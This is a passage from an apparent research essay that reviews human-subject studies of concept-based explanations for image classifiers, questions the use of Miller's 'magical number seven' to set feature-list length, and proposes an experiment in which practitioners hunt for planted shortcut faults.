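Accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher when people saw the concepts as well as the answer than when they saw the answer alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, and the improvement over the answer alone became just statistically significant. The people who used the controls may have been more careful to begin with, although excluding the others made no comparable difference for emails.

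On emails that the classifier got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the classifier's answer. This suggests that seeing the inputs to a linear layer can help people reject a wrong prediction, but the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

People also left many wrong concepts alone. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the classifier had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Even the participants who used the controls corrected only about half of the wrong ones. The concepts were six named, clearly visible features of a bird, such as a striped chest. Wrong values are presumably harder to spot when the features have no names.

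An earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), did include professionals. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a classifier that used 22 concepts. They were right 78.6% of the time when they adjusted concepts and 78.0% when they did not. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

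More worryingly, the classifier was right on 70% of the images, but the experts agreed with it 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone. When they adjusted concepts, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that adjusting concepts helps people trust the classifier about as much as they should. It could equally be that the experts adjusted concepts when they already disagreed with the answer.

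In the same paper, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a classifier. Seeing the classifier's concepts significantly improved their play. Adjusting the concepts did not, but it made players agree with the classifier more often, which Furby and colleagues warn can lead to too much trust.

*HIVE* (2021) found that participants who were given a visual explanation generally believed that the prediction was correct. It tested four kinds of explanation, two of which compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. A short list of features could easily have the same effect, so a test of sparse layers has to check whether people become more confident in faulty classifiers.

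*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* tested the prototype models unfairly, because it split the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one was active. A fair test of a sparse layer should show participants the weights and, when they examine a particular image, the feature values too.

### How many features can people use?

In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues justify the limit of five features per class by citing George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two". They take it to show that people can comfortably process up to five concepts at once.

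Miller, a psychologist, reviewed experiments on two other questions: how many levels of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, people can tell apart, and how many items, such as digits, they can repeat after hearing them once. Both numbers came out near seven, which he suspected was a coincidence. He also argued that the limit on memory applies to chunks, and that a familiar word is one chunk however many letters it has.

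People can look back at a feature list or take notes while reading it, so a limit on immediate memory doesn't determine how long the list can be. It is also unclear whether each feature counts as one chunk. "Red eye" probably does, but a feature that responds to snow and sometimes to dogs may not. And if people could handle only about seven things, five features per class would already be too many for comparing two classes that share none. Five is a reasonable choice for a designer who wants short lists, but Miller's paper gives no reason to prefer it to ten.

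There is little direct evidence on how many features people can use. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that people struggle to identify concepts in images when they have too many to consider, and that they prefer explanations with fewer than 32. By that standard, Wong and colleagues' usual 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet would be acceptable, but the 39 in their simulation study would be too many. However, people's preferences may not match what they can use, and unnamed features take more effort than named concepts. An experimenter could test this by giving different groups 5, 20 or 40 features per class and counting the faults each group finds.

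### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would plant faults in classifiers and ask practitioners to find them without a hint. Most of the parts already exist:

1. Train several classifiers with a planted shortcut and several without. Include an obvious shortcut such as a tag, a natural one such as water behind gulls, and a diffuse one such as a blurred background.
2. Check that each classifier learned what it was supposed to. Adebayo and colleagues add the signal to images that the classifier had not assigned to the target class, and measure how often it then predicts that class. They call a classifier faulty if this happens more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happens less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.
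3. Recruit people who build or audit classifiers for a living, and assign them at random to a sparse layer, a dense layer or no layer. Give everyone the predictions and a set of misclassified images, since an engineer would have those anyway.
4. Show the dense group as many features per class as the sparse group, choosing the heaviest after standardising, and illustrate both lists with the same kind of photographs.
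5. Ask each person to write down suspected faults as claims that can be tested, such as "adding water to a photograph raises its gull score".
6. Test every claim on the original classifier, using altered images and an irrelevant alteration as a control.

Each person should judge only one classifier, or at least only their first judgment should count. Someone who has found a hospital tag in one classifier will look for tags in the next, so they are no longer judging without a hint.

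If the sparse layer has dropped the planted shortcut, even a perfect reader will miss the fault, and the result should count against the method. The experimenters should record these cases separately from those in which the reader overlooked a listed feature, because better photographs or more training might help a reader who overlooked the feature but can't help one who was never shown it.

Experimenters need to track false alarms as carefully as successes. Suppose people with the sparse layer find the planted fault in 60% of faulty classifiers but also report a nonexistent fault in half of the sound ones, while people with the dense layer find 45% and raise a false alarm in a tenth. Most teams would be better off with the dense layer, because somebody has to spend a day collecting and testing images to check each false alarm. The experimenters also can't count a claim as false just because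 they didn't plant the fault, since a classifier trained on real photographs will have picked up shortcuts of its own, and finding one of those is a success.

The results should also include how long people take to find faults. If both groups find the same faults, but the sparse group takes ten minutes and the dense group takes an hour, the sparse layer was worth fitting. Researchers can measure this difference by setting a fixed time limit and recording when each person writes down each claim.

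The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 30% one takes about 93 participants per group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with three groups would therefore need about 280 practitioners, more than five times as many as in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Comparing several list lengths or kinds of shortcut would take more.
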